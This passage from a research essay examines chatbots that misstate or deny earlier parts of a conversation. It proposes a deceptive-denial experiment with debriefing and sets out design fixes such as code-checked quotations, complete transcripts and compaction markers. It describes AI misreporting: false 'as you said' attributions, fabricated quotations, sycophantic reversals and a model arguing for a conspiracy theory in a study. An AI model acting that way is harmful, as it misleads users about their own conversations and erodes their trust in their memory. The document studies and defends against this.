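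Groups of 138 are enough for one comparison. If the researchers compare the denial with each of the other three replies, they have three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% limit by three corrects for this and raises the number to 185 per group, or 740 in total. The researchers would also need to replace participants who don't pay attention. Chan and colleagues replaced 39 people who failed attention checks to get 200 usable responses. At that rate, about one in six, the researchers would need to recruit almost 900 people.

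All these numbers are for one disputed statement per person. Disputing several statements would provide more data, but answers from the same person are related, so ten answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of ten people. Repeated denials might also make participants suspicious.

### Undoing the deception

People in the denial group would leave with a false impression of the conversation, and perhaps of their own memory, unless the researchers corrected it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers told the model in its instructions that participants had agreed to temporary deception, and afterwards told the participants that some of the advice had been wrong. The same approach would suit this experiment, and there is good evidence that such debriefing mostly works.

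Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, tested a debriefing after trying to convince 123 people that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. Before the debriefing, 81 of them (66%) remembered the event or believed it had happened. The interviewer then revealed that the researchers had invented it, and explained why they had done so and how memories can become distorted. Immediately afterwards, 17 of 118 people (14%) still remembered or believed it, and three days later 12 of 101 (12%) did.

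Belief in the event fell at once, while memory of it faded more slowly. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event just after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened, which matches what Clark and colleagues found with doctored videos. Three days later, two people still remembered the event and believed it had happened, but they may really have got lost on another occasion.

Some of the original reports may not have been memories. In the follow-up survey, 17% of people said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. Participants might also go along with a chatbot, so the proposed experiment should ask whether they did.

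Greene and Murphy showed a larger group of people invented news stories about COVID-19, then debriefed them by explaining that the stories were false and giving the correct information. Among the 1,547 people who completed a follow-up a week later, the rate of false memories had fallen from 12% to 7.25%, and the average rating of how true the stories seemed had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. Everyone was debriefed, for ethical reasons, so some of the decline may reflect the passage of time. People were still more likely to report remembering false stories they had seen the week before than new ones, even though they found the earlier stories less believable.

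A chatbot can also correct false beliefs that a chatbot created. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and their belief in it rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told them about the deception, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The researchers measured this immediately, so the correction may have weakened later. The participants had rated the misleading model as more collaborative than one that argued against the theory, so researchers can't rely on people to notice the deception themselves.

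The debriefing in the proposed experiment could be more concrete than in any of these studies, because the transcript still exists. The researchers would show participants the original message next to the denial, explain that the denial was scripted, and tell those who had remembered the statement that they had been right. They would then repeat the questions about recollection and belief, and again a few days later. Someone other than the original experimenter should send the follow-up, as Greene and colleagues arranged, so that participants feel less pressure to give the expected answer. The follow-up should also ask how much participants trust their own memory, since correcting one false belief may not restore that trust.

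## Making models quote the conversation and products keep the record

At the end of the proposed experiment, researchers would show participants the chatbot's original message next to its denial. In a real dispute, a chatbot could similarly find its original message before answering and quote it to the user. This works only if the product has kept the transcript and something more reliable than the model checks the quotation against it.

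### Answering "you said X earlier"

The procedure below is a proposal. Developers already use most of its parts, but mainly to quote documents.

1. Identify the claim: what the user thinks was said, and who is supposed to have said it.
2. Search the full transcript, including any part the model can no longer see. A model can read a short transcript from start to finish. For a long one, the software searches for distinctive words and for similar meanings, then loads the messages around each result.
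3. Ask the model which passage, if any, matches the claim, and have it give the message number.
4. Use ordinary code to fetch that message and confirm that the chatbot sent it and that the user saw this version. If the model wrote out the quotation itself, the code also compares the wording with the transcript.
5. Let the code put the passage into the reply, with its message number and speaker.
6. Let the model write the rest of the reply.

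Software can copy a sentence without using a model, though it needs one to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Willison describes a method that Matt Yeung calls Deterministic Quoting, in which the software copies quotations directly from the source so that the model cannot reword them. With this method, the model in the lease conversation could still pick the wrong message, but it could not change "two months" in message 4 to "one month".

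Code should also check whether the transcript is complete, because a model often cannot tell. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations by prioritizing "the newest and most relevant information". Messages could therefore be missing from the middle even if the first one is still there. Code can detect this by checking that the message numbers run from 1 to the latest without a gap.

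The procedure should run even when the user has not objected. When the model wrote "As you said, one month's notice is enough", the tenant noticed, but many users would not. Bensen explains why with an idea from conversation analysis, the study of how people talk to each other. People usually learn from a reply that they have been misunderstood, and they correct the mistake in their next turn. They have much less reason to do so when a false restatement is presented as something already agreed. The software could therefore scan each draft reply for phrases such as "as you said" and "I never said", and require a supporting passage before sending it. The scan would miss less obvious wording, such as "One month was your figure."

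### Three justified replies

Suppose that the tenant objects in message 13, "You told me my lease requires two months' notice." The right reply depends on what the software has and what it finds:

| Record | Search result | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 earlier messages | Message 4 matches | "Yes. In message 4 I wrote: 'Your lease requires two months' notice.' I was wrong to say one month in message 12, and wrong to say it was your figure." |
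| All 12 earlier messages, but message 4 only says "The clause you pasted covers notice" | No match from the chatbot | "I searched all 12 messages and didn't find one where I said that. The clause you pasted in message 3 does give two months, so you may be thinking of that." |
| Messages 7 to 12 only | No match | "My record of this chat starts at message 7, so I can't tell whether I said that. If you can still see the earlier messages, could you paste the one you mean?" |

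The model can give the first reply from an incomplete record, since one matching passage is enough, but the second requires a complete record because the statement could be in any missing message. In the third case, the model must also stop relying on "As you said, one month's notice is enough", since it can no longer check whether the tenant said so. If the tenant pastes the missing message, the model can work from it but should say that the text came from the tenant, not from its own record.

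"I didn't find one" is better than "I never said that", even when the record is complete, because a search can miss things. Suppose again that users are right in 70 of 100 disputes, and that the search finds 90% of the statements the chatbot really made. It then finds nothing in the 30 disputes in which the user is wrong and in seven in which the user is right, so a flat denial would be false in seven of 37 cases, or about one in five. If the search found 99% of the statements, a denial would be false in about 2% of the cases in which it found nothing.

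### When a checked quotation still misleads

Exact text comparison works well for verifying quotations but not for testing a user's claim. If the tenant writes "You said I had to give eight weeks", a search for "eight weeks" finds nothing, though the tenant clearly means message 4. The comparison should therefore apply only to words that the model presents as a quotation. It should ignore differences in line breaks or the style of quotation marks, which can make a correct quotation fail, but it should never ignore a number or a "not".

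A quotation can also be exact but misleading. If a chatbot wrote that a ticket was "refundable until Friday" and later quotes only the word "refundable", the quotation passes the check but omits the deadline. Quoting at least the whole sentence prevents the worst cases and lets the user judge whether it supports the claim.

After compaction, the model may quote the summary as if it were the transcript. A quotation such as "Notice period: one month" would match the summary word for word, so a careless check would approve it. The simplest protection is to number only the original messages, so that the model has no message number to cite for a quotation from the summary.

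The system in *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) has a related flaw. It stores the chatbot's beliefs and logs every change to them. The chatbot can say "I was wrong about X—I said u, it is v" only if the log contains a matching correction, and in tests with a small Qwen model this rule held every time. But the software takes *u* from the belief store, so the chatbot may claim to have said something it never told the user. Checking what the chatbot said requires a transcript, because the log records only changes in belief.

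The application can also attribute a message to the wrong speaker, so the code should take the speaker from a log of who actually sent each message. For text that a developer wrote in advance, the log needs to record both the name it appeared under and who wrote it. The chatbot can then reply, "That message appeared under my name, but the company wrote it", which is fair to the user who relied on the message.

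Regenerated replies cause a different problem, because the transcript may contain a reply that the user read and then replaced. If the chatbot quotes that reply without comment, the user may look for it in the visible conversation and not find it. If the chatbot ignores it, the chatbot denies something the user did read. A reply such as "In an earlier version of message 4, which you replaced, I wrote..." avoids both problems.

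### Why an unchecked quotation may be worse than a bare denial

A model can write quotation marks and a message number as easily as any other text. If it answers "In message 4 I wrote: 'One month's notice is enough'", and no code has checked the quotation, the tenant is worse off than after "I never said two months". The quotation implies that the chatbot has looked at the record. Unlike a denial, it also supplies alternative wording, so it could lead the tenant to adopt a false detail as well as drop a true one. And because people mostly remember the gist of a conversation, few could say confidently that the chatbot had not written those words.

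The exchange about the robber's tattoo in Chan and colleagues' experiment was of this kind, but we can't tell from it whether the chatbot's mention of records made the difference. The proposed experiment could test this by adding a false quotation as a fifth reply, which would require about 138 more people.

Quotations may sway models too. Bensen cites *SycEval*, a study of sycophancy, which found that models were especially likely to give up a correct answer when the user's objection included a citation. A user who pastes "You wrote: 'Your holiday is approved'" may be mistaken or lying, so the software should check users' quotations against the transcript as well as the model's.

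### What the product has to keep

The most important requirement is a full transcript that compaction cannot alter. OpenAI tells developers that they can reduce delay by dropping everything before the latest compaction from what they send to the model. This is sensible for the model's input, but OpenAI's example code also turns off OpenAI's own storage, so a developer who keeps the conversation only in that input would delete the only copy of the older messages. The compacted version is encrypted, so nobody could read the older messages in it. A safer design writes each message to a separate log as soon as it appears and shortens only the copy that goes to the model.

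Developers can also make compaction less harmful. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the most recent turns word for word and summarises only the older ones. This helps with a dispute about the last few messages, but not with one about message 4 of a very long chat. Developers who write their own summary instructions could also ask for a message number beside every figure and commitment, such as "Notice period: two months (assistant, message 4)". The summary could still be wrong, but the software could use the number to find the original message in the transcript.

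Users need to know when compaction has happened. *Session Compaction*, a draft by the developer benbrandt dated 22 July 2026, proposes a standard notice for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the programs people use them in. Agents that follow the protocol currently have to leave compaction unreported, report it in their own non-standard way, or mention it in an ordinary chat message. Under the proposal, the program would display a marker at the point in the conversation where compaction occurred. The marker would show whether compaction is in progress, completed, failed or cancelled, and would stay in place when the user reconnects.

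Products could also let users open the marker and read the summary. The readable summary leaves out hidden instructions and may omit other things the model retained, so a missing detail suggests but does not prove that the model no longer has it.

Some products already have such a marker. TypingMind, a chat application, summarises a long conversation when it fills about 70% of the context window. The full history stays in the chat, and users can expand a "Context summarized" checkpoint to read the summary, but in the team version administrators decide whether users see it.

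Edits and deletions should leave a visible trace too. The product could mark an edited message and keep the earlier version, and leave a placeholder in place of a deleted one. If a safety filter withdraws a reply halfway through, the log should keep the part the user had already read. Without these traces, the software would wrongly treat the record as complete, and the chatbot would give the second reply when only the third is justified.

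A voice product should save a transcript after every call and mark it as a transcription. If the dispute depends on a single word, the chatbot should say, "According to the voice transcript, I said that email is fine, but the transcript may contain errors."

### Facts that keep their source

Stored memories need a source for the same reason. In Kwon's tests, mem0 stored an offhand remark about Alice's promotion as a fact. A better entry would keep the remark, with the date, the speaker, a link to the message and a note that nobody had confirmed it. The chatbot could then write, "On 22 June you mentioned in passing that Alice had become an admin", which the user can confirm or correct. The note is not enough by itself, since in Kwon's tests it reduced the models' mistakes but did not prevent them all.

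Cochinescu's system labels each claim with its source: the model's own training, a document search, an inference, or the user. The software assigns the label by recording which step produced the claim, rather than relying on the model to identify the source. The chatbot never presents a user's claim as its own knowledge, however confident the system is. But it says only "I believe" before such a claim and does not mention that the user supplied it, which is the information that matters in a dispute over who said what.

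A product can also check a fact against the conversation before storing it. Zhang and Li have a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how well the source supports a fact, and store the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. On their artificial examples this worked almost perfectly, and only 1.2% of the stored facts were false. Conversations from two existing research collections were much harder:

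| Test | False facts stored | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, very long conversations | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat, shorter conversations | 22 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

These counts follow from the percentages Zhang and Li report. In the first test, the check rejected most of the false facts but also many correct ones, mainly those the speakers had only implied. In the second, it accepted more than half of the false facts, even though the correct version of each was already in memory, which should have made the false ones easier to spot. Such a check is therefore useful as a filter, but stored facts that pass it still need a link to the original message.

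### What Claude and ChatGPT offer

Both companies have features that cover parts of the procedure. On paid plans, users can ask Claude to search their past chats, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. The search appears as a step in the conversation, and the answer includes links to the original chats. In September 2025, Willison noted that the feature searched the raw conversations instead of summaries, which makes it well suited to finding exact words.

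An empty result from this search does not justify a denial, because the search does not cover every chat. From an ordinary chat, Claude can search only chats outside projects, and within a project it can search only that project's chats. It cannot search incognito chats, and some companies' encryption settings prevent it from searching at all. After a search from an ordinary chat, a careful reply would be "I didn't find it in your chats outside projects."

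Claude also has a separate memory, which saves individual topics as the user chats. Users can read and edit the entries, but on company accounts the system does not log a member's edits, so an administrator could not later find out what an entry used to contain. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans. In a dispute, asking Claude to search for the conversation and quote it is better than asking what it remembers.

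ChatGPT's memories were originally not linked to the conversations they came from, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes OpenAI's January 2026 announcement that any past chat used to answer a question now appears as a source. The list can still have gaps, and ChatGPT omits these sources when a user shares a conversation through a link, so the recipient cannot use them to check a claim about an earlier chat.

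Anthropic's *Citations* describes a more precise tool for developers who use Claude. The tool attaches the exact supporting passage, and its position, to statements in Claude's answer. It works on documents, so developers have to supply the transcript as a document. For transcripts, Anthropic recommends a format that lets developers divide the text into blocks, such as one per message.

Block numbers start at 0, so message 4 is block 3. A developer who forgets this will credit the passage to message 3, and because the user and chatbot take turns, the quotation will appear under the wrong speaker's name.

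Developers can also keep a summary separate from the transcript by putting it in a document's "context" field, which Claude can read but not cite. If the summary were a second document, Claude could cite it too, because citations must be enabled for all documents in a request or none.

Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real passage, but not that every statement gets a citation. A request for an answer in a strict data format may produce few citations or none. The software should search again when a citation is missing, and never treat its absence as evidence that the chatbot did not say something.

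### Rules, prompts and training

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives a model's earlier messages no authority as instructions, so a model has no duty to defend them and can write, "I said one month, and that was wrong." According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises is relevant when a user says "You told me X", which may be false, and the section on limits is relevant when a model needs to say "I can't see that part of our conversation". But these rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its released models did not yet fully follow them.

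The easiest way to change a chatbot's behaviour is to add an instruction such as "Before you say what either of us said earlier, quote the message." This may help when the message is still in the context window, but the model can invent the quotation, and no instruction can bring back a message that the model did not receive. Anthropic reported in an earlier version of its guide that its citation feature was significantly more likely than instructions alone to cite the most relevant passages. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature also missed fewer relevant passages and cited fewer irrelevant ones. The tests concerned quotations from documents, not disputes about a conversation.

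Training could make a model better at recognising its own messages and more likely to search before it answers. Like an instruction, though, training is limited when the text is missing, and it can shift a model towards accepting or rejecting every claim. Feedback had mixed effects in the word task, so correcting a model during the chat is no substitute for training. Code, by contrast, guarantees that quotations match the transcript whichever model is used, so a developer can change the model without measuring this again. The developer still needs to test whether the model picks the right passage.

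In Cochinescu's test, the rule enforced by code never failed, but the system was much less reliable at judging users' corrections. When it held a belief on the subject, it accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. Including the corrections it accepted automatically because it held no belief on the subject, the figures were 87.5% and 42%. The test covered only 60 facts, and the model had only half a billion parameters. A current model would probably judge better. Cochinescu left testing users' trust for a later study.

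### Privacy, delay and unopened links

A complete transcript also preserves everything the user confided. Keeping every edited and deleted message would help in a dispute, but a user who deletes a message about their health wants it gone. One compromise is to erase the text and keep only a placeholder with the message number, speaker and time. The chatbot can then tell the user that a message is missing without having access to its text. If the user deletes the whole chat, the placeholders should be deleted too, and the third reply is then the only one the chatbot can give.

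When a user deletes a chat, some products keep the memories that came from it, even though the evidence for them is gone. In Claude's earlier memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. In the current one, as in ChatGPT, the memories stay until the user deletes them separately. A product could solve this by asking, whenever someone deletes a chat, whether to delete its memories too.

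Exact quotation creates a privacy risk. If a chatbot quotes a past conversation about a divorce while the user is sharing their screen, it reveals more than a vague reference would. The software could show only the date and topic at first and let the user open the quotation.

The checks themselves add little delay. In Cochinescu's system, the bookkeeping took 0.08 milliseconds for a 24-turn conversation, while one answer from the model took about 107 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from calls to a model. Zhang and Li's check takes about a third of a second per fact, so 20 facts from one chat would take five to seven seconds. Their faster version would take about half a second, but it is less reliable on long conversations. Users don't have to wait for either version, since a product can store facts in the background. A search for a disputed statement has to finish before the reply,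 but few messages would need one.

Searching the transcript only when the model seems unsure could save time, but in Cochinescu's results the probability that the model assigned to its own answers was a poor guide to when to search. It scored 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed scored 0.66, but this took eight extra answers for each new fact, which would often be more work than searching the transcript every time.

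Finally, a link helps only users who open it. Claude's links lead to a past chat, which may be long, and the user still has to find the sentence. Users who don't open the link see only the chatbot's account of what it said, and the link may make that account look better supported than it is. The reply itself should include the quotation, with a link for users who want to see the surrounding messages.
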